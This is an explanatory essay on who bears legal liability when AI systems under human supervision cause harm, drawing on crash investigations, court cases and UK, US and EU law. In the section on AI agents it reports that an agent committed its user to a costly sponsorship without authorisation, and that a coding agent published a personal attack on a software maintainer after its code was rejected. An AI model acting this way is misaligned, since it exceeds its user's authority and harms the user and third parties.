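American lawyers often describe reasonable care with a formula from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner had a duty to take a precaution if its burden (B) was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. He concluded that the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours. With AI, too, the precaution is often to have a person keep watch.

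Few precautions eliminate a risk completely, so the burden of a precaution should be weighed against the expected loss it would prevent. Berz points out that the formula is not part of English law. English judges weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm, the burden of precautions and the social value of the activity, but they do not calculate. The formula resembles the rule for deciding whether to override a single output, but here it applies to whether an organisation should have people review outputs at all.

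Suppose it costs a company £5 to review each of an AI's outputs, and one output in 1,000 contains an error that causes a loss of £20,000. Without review, the expected loss is £20 per output. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors saves an average of £12 per output, which is more than the review costs, so reasonable care requires it. A reviewer who catches only 10% saves £2, so reasonable care doesn't require the review. The reviewer has to catch at least 25% of the errors for the review to be worth the money, and more if she also introduces errors into correct outputs.

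If courts apply the formula only to review, a company with tired, untrained reviewers could argue that their work isn't worth its cost, and would then have to take less care than a company with good reviewers. Courts can avoid this by considering what else the company could have done. The last three precautions in the table illustrate this with invented figures.

| Precaution | Cost per output | Loss prevented per output | Required? |
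|---|---|---|---|
| Good review, which catches 60% of harmful errors | £5 | £12 | Yes |
| Poor review, which catches 10% | £5 | £2 | No |
| More time and training, to turn poor review into good review | £3 extra | £10 extra | Yes |
| Poor review of only the riskiest fifth of outputs, which contain 80% of harmful errors | £1 | £1.60 | Yes |
| An automated check that catches 70% of harmful errors | £0.50 | £14 | Yes |

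A company with poor reviewers can't use the second row as an excuse if it could have paid for the third. One precaution can also make another unnecessary. The automated check would cut the expected loss to £6 per output. A good reviewer who caught 60% of what remained would then save only £3.60, less than the £5 she costs, so the company could reasonably stop reviewing every output, even with good reviewers.

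The injured person usually has to identify the precaution that the company should have taken, so a court may never consider an option that nobody mentions. The formula also depends on figures that people may not have. Berz argues that opacity makes it impossible to estimate the risk in an individual case well enough to use the formula. This is a serious problem for a doctor with one patient, but a hospital can count how often an AI's outputs are wrong without understanding how it produces them.

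### Is the burden of checking opaque AI infinite?

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (online digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) that the Hand formula breaks down when people have to check opaque AI. Htin gives the example of a hospital AI that detects tumours from patterns in a scan that people can't see. Because no doctor can verify these patterns, Htin concludes that the burden of checking "effectively approaches infinity".

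In the worked example, though, opacity reduces the benefit of review and leaves its burden much the same. A doctor can still spend five minutes looking at the scan, but she will catch almost nothing. The formula wouldn't require her to look, so Htin reaches the right answer on that point. But an infinite burden would suggest that nobody could do anything about the risk. If the doctor's review is useless, that is only a reason to look for a better precaution.

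The doctor may also be able to check the result without seeing the pattern. A biopsy can show, at a finite cost, whether a lump is cancerous, regardless of how the AI detected it. Htin's claim is stronger when no such test exists. If an AI predicts that a healthy person will develop cancer within ten years, a doctor can't confirm that today. Even then, the hospital could test the system on old scans of patients whose later health it already knows.

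Htin doesn't conclude that people should give up on taking care. Htin proposes replacing the vague duty to watch the AI with more specific duties:

- Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do. A judge might have to record their own reasoning before seeing an AI's risk score, for example, and staff would practise dealing with the system's failures.
- Developers would have to show that they had followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks. If they couldn't, a court would presume that they had been negligent when their system caused harm that nobody could explain.
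- Both would have to monitor the system after its release and deployers would report serious failures to a central database. Developers would have to fix known faults, which is often cheap because they can send out updates online.

The duty to fix known faults fits the Hand formula well, because the burden is small and it is already clear that the faults can cause harm. Following a recognised standard is weaker evidence of care. The cost of complying is easy to calculate, but a court would also need to know how much harm compliance prevents. A developer can complete all the required documents for a system that still makes dangerous mistakes.

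Htin would also treat it as a breach of duty to use an opaque system for high-stakes decisions without aids such as a map of the data that most influenced the output. Experiments so far give little reason to think that such aids help reviewers catch more errors, and the formula doesn't require a precaution that prevents almost no loss. Practice with failures looks more promising, since programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more hidden faults after learning which of their earlier solutions had failed. A hospital could test its triage nurses on invented patients before and after similar practice, and compare the share of dangerous placements they catch.

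## Who is responsible when the supervisor had no realistic chance to intervene?

If a supervisor had no realistic chance to intervene, she wasn't careless, and responsibility moves to the people who designed the system or decided how she would supervise it. Still, people often blame the supervisor first. In many cases she did have some chance to intervene and missed it, so a court has to divide the fault between her and the companies involved.

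### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. That was a serious mistake, but the plane's design made it harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. When the nose rose too high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall.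 The warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus knew that this type of sensor could ice up and had begun replacing it, but this plane still had the old ones. American journalists mainly blamed the pilots.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine display that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Most people blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction unless patients complained of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. After a sudden, well-publicised accident, by contrast, people start assigning blame long before the investigation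 ends.

Elish studied public perceptions of a few famous accidents, not court judgments, so the article doesn't show how often the law makes the same mistake. In civil claims, employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, a rule called vicarious liability. If the nurse in the emergency department was careless, the man with the head injury would claim against the hospital. But she could still lose her job or licence, and vicarious liability doesn't protect anyone from prosecution.

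### The Uber test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The table summarises the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

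| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other" and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
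| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when she steered | Turned the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its human operators to prepare for this.

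Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the emergency continued after the delay, the system would brake hard only when that could prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

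The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. That was a realistic but narrow chance, since drivers in published studies take an average of 2.72 seconds to respond to a request to take over. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. But she would have had no chance if she had watched the road and relied on the car to warn her. She needed to brake about two seconds before impact to stop in time, and the system didn't recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

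Uber had also weakened its supervision of the operators. It used to put two people in each car, but removed the second about five months before the crash, after a new tablet made it easier to record problems. A camera in the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB thought regular reviews could have revealed operators using their phones.

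The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. These findings don't divide legal fault among the parties, and US law bars the use of the NTSB's report as evidence in a civil claim for damages.

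The legal consequences were less evenly spread. Elish notes that Tempe's police chief said soon after the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter that month. In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez, the operator, was the only person prosecuted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

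Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's idea perfectly. She had a real chance to prevent the crash and broke Uber's rule against using phones, so her prosecution wasn't obviously unfair. The idea better explains why only she faced charges, when other people had chosen to disable the Volvo's automatic braking and have her work alone. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second operator, kept the automatic braking on, and installed cameras that alerted operators when they looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber could have taken some of these precautions before the fatal crash.

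### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

Unlike Uber, which employed the person supervising its car, Tesla relies on its customers to supervise theirs. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside an SUV parked on the shoulder. The car hit the SUV, killing Benavides Leon and injuring Angulo.

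McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family. Their case against Tesla, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to trial in Miami in 2025 as a product liability claim, which concerns whether a product was defective or lacked adequate warnings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists three features that the claimants said the car should have had:

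- software that stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera that checked whether the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee, according to Fintool's *Tesla 243 million Autopilot verdict upheld*. It valued the claimants' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, roughly four times the $60 million settlement it had refused (Fortune, 2025).

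Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the loss. In England, an injured person can usually claim the whole loss from any liable defendant, who can then seek a contribution from the others. If an English court found a driver twice as much to blame as the manufacturer, it could still order the manufacturer to pay for all of the losses. The difference matters when the supervisor is an individual who can't afford to pay.

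Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the appeal as pending in summer 2026. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If that limit were based on Tesla's own share of compensatory damages, punitive damages would fall to about $128 million.

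The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, argues that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator and steering with one hand, which overrode the car's safety features. The Chamber says the three missing features were not standard at the time, and that a car that brakes for obstacles outside its lane could stop for imaginary dangers and get hit from behind. It also warns that manufacturers may abandon useful safety technology if including one feature makes them liable for leaving out others.

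The point about braking is good, because a feature that prevents one kind of crash may cause another. The argument is weaker for driver monitoring. Cadillac was already selling a car with a system that worked only on certain highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. After investigating a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB had recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Tesla could therefore foresee that some of its customers would stop watching the road. Still, a camera might not have helped with McGee, since he might have ignored an alert while he searched for his phone.

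McGee, like Vasquez, had a realistic chance to avoid the crash, but the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. A supervisor's carelessness therefore doesn't always excuse the company that designed the system. Fortune notes that many similar cases against Tesla had ended in dismissal or settlement, so the verdict is not a reliable guide to how other juries would decide.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

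The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 states in advance when the person in the driver's seat is responsible. It applies to vehicles that regulators have authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. While such a vehicle is driving itself, the Act calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or runs a red light, the user-in-charge is not guilty of an offence, but they are still responsible for matters such as insurance and making sure child passengers wear seat belts.

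The Act also regulates the handover. A car that needs its user to take over must issue a clear "transition demand" and give them enough time to take control safely. It must keep driving in the meantime and be able to deal safely with the situation if they don't respond. The user's protection ends when they take control or the time runs out. The company responsible for the car's self-driving must keep it up to the required standard, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation.

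An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact would not meet these requirements. But neither Uber's test car nor McGee's Tesla could have qualified for authorisation, because both needed a person to watch the road. In Britain, someone in the driver's seat of such a car would still be legally responsible for driving it. To try to stop drivers from misunderstanding this, the Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself without monitoring.

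The protection will depend on how much time the user gets to respond. The Act doesn't set a number of seconds, so regulators will have to decide how much is enough for people who are reading or watching a film. Average response times may not help them much, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to respond too late. The government has said it aims to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

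The nurse in the emergency department has no equivalent protection. She is nominally in charge of the queue throughout her shift, and the software never alerts her that a particular patient is now her responsibility. A hospital could adopt a similar arrangement, in which the software refers certain patients to her and she is answerable for her assessments of them. The hospital and the developer would then be answerable for the patients the software didn't refer.

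### When the injured person failed to intervene

When the person who could have intervened is also the one who suffers the loss, a court can reduce their compensation if their own carelessness contributed to the harm. This is called contributory negligence, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it can apply to AI, especially in business. Its examples, quoted by Pinsent Masons, are a user who ignores an AI system's instructions and warnings and one who fails "to intervene when errors first emerged".

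Suppose a fault makes a shop's AI agent start sending customers duplicate refunds at nine. The manager notices at ten but leaves the agent running until noon, by which time the shop has lost £30,000. If the shop sues the developer, a court might reduce the damages because of the manager's delay. It would have less reason to do so if the agent had sent all the refunds in two seconds, since nobody could have stopped it. The developer might still argue that the shop should have set a spending limit beforehand.

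Contributory negligence can reduce a claim but not defeat it. It also concerns only the claimant's own fault, so the nurse's failure to intervene wouldn't let the hospital pay the man with the head injury less. He had no control over the queue and probably didn't know that software was sorting it.

The hospital may also owe the patient a duty that it can't delegate. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the council had a duty to ensure that whoever gave the lesson took reasonable care. Hospitals owe patients a similar duty, so they can't escape liability just by handing their work to another company.

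It is less clear how this rule applies when the hospital delegates work to software. In *Woodland* the council was liable only if the people running the lesson had been careless, and software can't be careless in the legal sense because it isn't a person. The patient could argue that the company supplying the software was careless. A court might instead compare the software's decision with what a reasonable nurse would have done, but that would extend the rule.

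Developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to some claims. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable. This makes sense, since the developer of a model with thousands of harmless uses can't supervise them all. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can monitor customers and cut them off, whereas one that has published the model for anyone to download usually can't.

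### "The AI did it" and "you could have checked"

Companies might try to avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. California passed AB 316 to prevent this. Since January 2026, the law has applied to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that these defendants can't use the system's autonomy as a defence in its own right.

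AB 316 doesn't make these defendants automatically liable. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. So although the law prevents a gap in responsibility, a company that can no longer blame its software may have more reason to blame the person supervising it, using that person as a moral crumple zone.

A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page of its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt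 should have known to trust that page over the chatbot.

In June 2026, a German court rejected another version of the argument that users should check AI output. It held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results, according to *AI and Liability* by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026). Google had argued that users could check the summaries themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

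The argument that users can check is particularly weak when a summary harms someone other than the user. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because one of its summaries falsely identified him as a sex offender. MacIsaac knew this was false, but he couldn't make everyone who read it check. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes. He calculates that this could amount to 16,000 wrong summaries a second, assuming every Google search produces a summary.

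These decisions are consistent with the rulings against lawyers who cited invented cases, because the lawyers had a professional duty to check what they gave the court, while Moffatt was an ordinary customer. A company could reasonably rely on users to check its AI's output if those users had the skill, the time and a clear warning. Even then, a careless user and a careless company can both be responsible for the same harm.

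### AI agents that act without a supervisor watching

Even when nobody could have stopped an AI agent from causing harm at the time, several people may have had an earlier chance to prevent it. Yao describes a case first reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

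Heyneman couldn't intervene while he was asleep, but he could have told the agent not to agree to any payments. The company that built the agent could have made it ask for approval before committing him to spend money. The developer of the underlying model could have trained it to recognise that a request for meetings didn't include permission to buy a sponsorship. The businessman could have asked Heyneman himself to confirm the agreement. Any one of these precautions might have been enough.

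The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor want courts to look at the whole system in such cases. In *Locating Fault for AI Harms*, they apply systems theory, an approach from safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure of controls throughout an organisation or supply chain, not just the last person's mistake. The NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash shows the value of this approach. An investigator who looked only at the last six seconds would have found a distracted operator but missed the removal of her colleague five months earlier.

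The approach helps investigators find possible precautions more than it helps courts decide who should pay. Almost any accident looks preventable at many points once investigators know how it happened, and a court can't hold everyone liable who might have acted differently. It must decide which precautions were reasonable for each person, given what they knew and how much control they had. An investigation like the NTSB's could also cost more than a patient suing a hospital can afford.

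Yao instead proposes a standard of care for companies that build AI agents. A "Reasonable Agent" would have four features:

- It asks the user to confirm any action that is irreversible, affects other people, or has significant financial or legal consequences.
- It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when someone may rely on its advice.
- It periodically checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
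- It keeps records of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter.

Yao bases the proposal partly on how the law treats independent contractors. A homeowner who hires a roofer usually isn't liable for the roofer's carelessness, because the roofer decides how to do the work. Heyneman similarly chose the goal and left the method to the agent. Since nobody can sue the agent, Yao would place liability on the company that let it make large commitments without approval. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts or payments.

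If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao would free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product. Yao compares this to an employee who leaves work for a private purpose, for which the employer usually isn't liable. To decide whether the agent had abandoned the goal, a court would use its records to see whether the harmful step was a means to what the user had asked for. The Davos sponsorship was such a means, even though Heyneman hadn't authorised it.

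Courts could apply Yao's standard more easily than a general duty to build a safe agent, because they could check whether each feature exists. But a feature can exist without working. Few of Anthropic's paid testers, for example, refused the dangerous command their coding agent proposed. If approving a request shifts responsibility to the user, users could become moral crumple zones. Yao acknowledges that users may approve requests out of habit, and says researchers need to test the proposal. A court could require developers to show that users notice dangerous requests, not just that the agent asks for approval.

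The standard must also cover users who choose not to supervise. In another of Yao's cases, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 after its proposed code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to write code and blog, and hadn't read the post before publication. The operator had no chance to stop the post, but only because of how they had set up the agent. Yao would consider how much freedom they had knowingly given it and whether they had ignored warning signs.

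### Would supervisors pay less attention?

Making companies pay for more of the harm could give supervisors less reason to stay attentive. If Tesla had to pay for every crash involving Autopilot, drivers might feel freer to look for their phones while driving. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly objects that the Miami verdict makes manufacturers responsible for the behaviour of their most reckless customers.

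Dividing fault partly answers this objection. The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee, so the verdict didn't excuse drivers from watching the road. Drivers who stop watching also risk prosecution and their own lives. The objection is stronger for people who supervise AI from a desk, because they are in no physical danger and their employer usually pays for their mistakes. They can still lose their jobs if they neglect their work.

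The threat of punishment is also more likely to prevent some failures than others. It can persuade a supervisor to put her phone away, since that is a choice. It is less likely to keep her alert for hours while nothing happens, which the NTSB says people are very poor at. It might also make her override the system too often.

Companies can do more to prevent lapses of attention than supervisors can. Uber's new cameras could alert an operator within seconds of her looking away, which would probably have kept Vasquez more attentive than the threat of a harsher sentence. If companies don't have to pay for lapses they could have prevented, they have less reason to install such cameras or employ a second operator. A fair division would hold supervisors responsible for ignoring a danger they could have dealt with, and companies responsible for giving them a job that people can't reliably do.

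## How can an injured person succeed if carelessness cannot be proved?

An injured person who can't prove carelessness directly may still persuade a court to infer it from the accident itself or from the defendant's failure to keep records. Otherwise they need a law that makes someone pay without proof of carelessness. An EU law will do this for software from 9 December 2026, but English law mostly doesn't.

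In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the defendant was probably careless and that the harm probably wouldn't have happened but for that carelessness. "Probably" means a chance of more than 50%. The man with the head injury could run into difficulty for several reasons:

- Opacity: his lawyers can't find out why the software put him near the bottom of the queue, so they can't trace the placement to a careless decision by its developer.
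- Missing logs: the hospital may have no record of what was on the nurse's screen or which version of the software was running.
- Several contributors: one company trained the underlying model, another turned it into a triage product, and the hospital chose the settings. Each can blame the others.

### If a careful reviewer might have missed the error

Suppose a hospital carelessly leaves its triage system without a reviewer at night, and the system's errors injure 100 patients, who each lose £100,000. A careful reviewer would have caught 40% of such errors. If nothing distinguishes one patient's case from another's, all 100 claims may fail, because each patient would probably have been injured anyway. If a careful reviewer would have caught 60%, all 100 patients can receive full compensation, including about 40 who would have been injured anyway.

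| Errors a careful reviewer would catch | Loss the hospital caused | What it pays under the but-for test | What it would pay for lost chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £4 million | Nothing | £4 million |
| 60% | £6 million | £10 million | £6 million |

The last column shows what would happen if courts compensated each patient for the lost chance of avoiding injury. The House of Lords declined to do this in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had wrongly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by about nine months. The delay cut his chance of surviving ten years disease-free from 42% to 25%. He lost, by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

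Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought it irrational to give full compensation to a patient who had a 60% chance of recovery and nothing to one who had a 40% chance. Baroness Hale, in the majority, pointed out that paying for lost chances would also reduce payments to people who now receive full compensation, as in the table's second row. English courts do compensate some lost chances of financial gain, for instance when a solicitor's missed deadline costs a client the chance to sue.

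The 50% threshold could matter a lot for human oversight, because reviewers in experiments often catch fewer than half of an AI's errors. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 39%. An organisation that skipped review might avoid liability by citing such figures to argue that a reviewer would have made no difference.

An average needn't decide an individual case, though. Suppose half of the triage system's errors leave a warning sign in the patient's notes. Careful reviewers catch 70% of those errors and 10% of the rest, which is still 40% of all errors. The man's notes mention vomiting, which is a warning sign, so a careful reviewer would probably have caught the error.

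The hospital also couldn't defend itself by arguing that its reviewer would have been careless. In *Bolitho*, a doctor failed to come to a child who was struggling to breathe, and said she wouldn't have inserted a breathing tube if she had come. The House of Lords held that this would not have excused her if every careful doctor would have inserted one. The family lost only because responsible doctors disagreed about whether to insert the tube. Likewise, if every careful nurse would have moved the man up, it doesn't matter how many tired nurses wouldn't have. Catch rates therefore matter mainly for errors that a careful reviewer could reasonably miss.

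### How courts deal with missing evidence

Sometimes the accident itself is evidence of carelessness. In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a customs officer as he walked past a warehouse. The court held that it could infer negligence if the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident, such accidents don't normally happen when people take care, and the defendant gave no explanation.

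A hospital's AI agent that ordered a hundred times the normal dose of a drug might justify the same inference. One wrong ranking in a triage queue is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because even carefully built software ranks some patients wrongly. The hospital and the developer also share control of the software, so the error wouldn't show which of them had been careless.

Courts can be more generous to the claimant when the defendant is to blame for the lack of evidence. *You could be liable for not using AI*, by the barrister Mandagere (2026), cites *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), in which an employer had failed to measure the noise that a worker said had damaged his hearing. The Court of Appeal held that in such a case judges should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks courts might do the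 same if a developer failed to make its system record certain inputs when it should have. But this helps only if the defendant had a duty to keep the record, and there may be no log that would explain an opaque model's output.

Experts can fill some of the gaps by experimenting on the system, as the taskforce also suggests. An expert could run the man's notes through the same version of the software 1,000 times, then correct a suspected fault and run them again. If he was placed near the bottom in 950 runs before the correction and 50 after it, the fault probably caused his placement, even if nobody could explain how the model worked. A nurse's decision can't be rerun under the same conditions, so an AI's decision can be easier to investigate in this way than a person's.

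The expert would need access to the right version of the software, which the developer may have replaced. APIL, the personal injury lawyers' association, points out that someone injured by a physical product usually has the product but is unlikely to have access to the software running it. Getting access is particularly hard before a claim begins, when a lawyer has to decide whether to take the case.

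### When several parties contributed

Suppose the model's developer, the triage company and the hospital were each careless, and each delayed the man by an hour, so he waited three hours. Surgeons could have saved him from serious injury if he had waited less than 90 minutes. If only one of the three had been careful, he would still have waited two hours and suffered the same injury, so all three could escape liability on a strict but-for test.

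English courts can avoid this result by asking whether each party materially contributed to the harm. *AI and liability* (2026), law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the taskforce's final statement, says courts already do this for some industrial diseases and clinical negligence. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why they couldn't do the same for AI. The approach doesn't help when the man can't show that a party contributed at all.

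*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) goes further. Workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists couldn't tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held each employer liable because each had materially increased the risk. According to Mandagere, the taskforce thinks the "black box" nature of AI might lead courts to relax the usual test in a similar way.

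Courts have kept this exception narrow. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a hospital gave a premature baby too much oxygen and he went blind, but his prematurity could have caused the blindness in several other ways. The House of Lords would not assume that the oxygen was responsible. The case of a patient whose injury might be due to an AI error, a nurse's mistake or the illness itself looks more like *Wilsher* than like the asbestos cases. Enough access and money may also make it possible to work out why an AI system erred, whereas nobody could have traced the asbestos fibre that caused the cancer.

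The taskforce generally thinks AI's causation problems are "neither more severe nor different in kind" from those in other areas. It compares an AI to a child, whose deliberate acts usually don't break the link between someone else's carelessness and the harm.

The taskforce is probably right that courts have dealt with causes at least as obscure. But a flexible rule helps only people who can afford to find out how a court will apply it. APIL warns that any law firm taking on an AI case would run a very large risk, and that injured people may struggle to find a lawyer. Spending £40,000 on experts to test a triage system makes little sense if the claim is worth £30,000, however good the legal argument. Matthew Lavy, who led the taskforce's drafting team, said at the launch that certainty about causation might have to wait for decided cases.

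None of these rules helps if everyone took reasonable care and the AI still injured someone. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as saying "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means the injured person bears the loss.

### Why an AI isn't treated like an employee

Vicarious liability makes a hospital pay for a nurse's carelessness. English law doesn't extend this to mistakes made by the hospital's software, because the rule requires a wrong committed by another person, and an AI isn't a legal person. The hospital can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

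An injured patient may also be able to rely on the hospital's non-delegable duty to its patients. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the organisation had to prevent, even if allowing the use of AI was not negligent. In the taskforce's example, which Mandagere cites, an NHS trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool can't escape liability by blaming the developer.

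This could help the man with the head injury, who might not have to prove that anyone at the hospital was careless. But it goes further than *Woodland*, the swimming lesson case, so a court may not accept it. These duties also exist only in certain relationships, such as between hospitals and patients or employers and employees. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot may have no such relationship with the robot's owner.

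Parliament could let injured people succeed without proving that the deployer was careless, and without making AI a legal person. Under the Animals Act 1971, a tiger's keeper is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was, and the court doesn't have to decide whether the tiger was at fault. A statute could similarly make deployers liable whenever an AI did something that would have been careless if an employee had done it. This would suit a triage system, since courts know how to judge a nurse's decisions, but it would be harder to apply to an AI that does work no person could do.

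Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car that the government has listed as automated causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to find the fault in the software. APIL wants to extend the Act to all automated driving technology. In February 2026, it complained that the government had not yet listed any vehicles.

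### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly includes software. According to its preamble, this covers AI systems, including those used over the internet, and their developers count as manufacturers. A company that sells someone else's system under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

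A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product might change as it learns. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, so an AI developer can't defend itself merely by saying that nobody expected what its system did.

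A developer can't rely on a human supervisor to excuse a defect either. Under the preamble, lapses of concentration are a foreseeable part of how people use machinery, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the nurse's mistake and a defect in the software both contributed to the man's injury, the developer would still owe him full compensation. A court could reduce it only if the man, or someone he was responsible for, was at fault.

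The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present complicated evidence in a form people can understand. In some cases, the court must presume that part of the claim is true.

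| What the injured person establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this risk | The product was defective |
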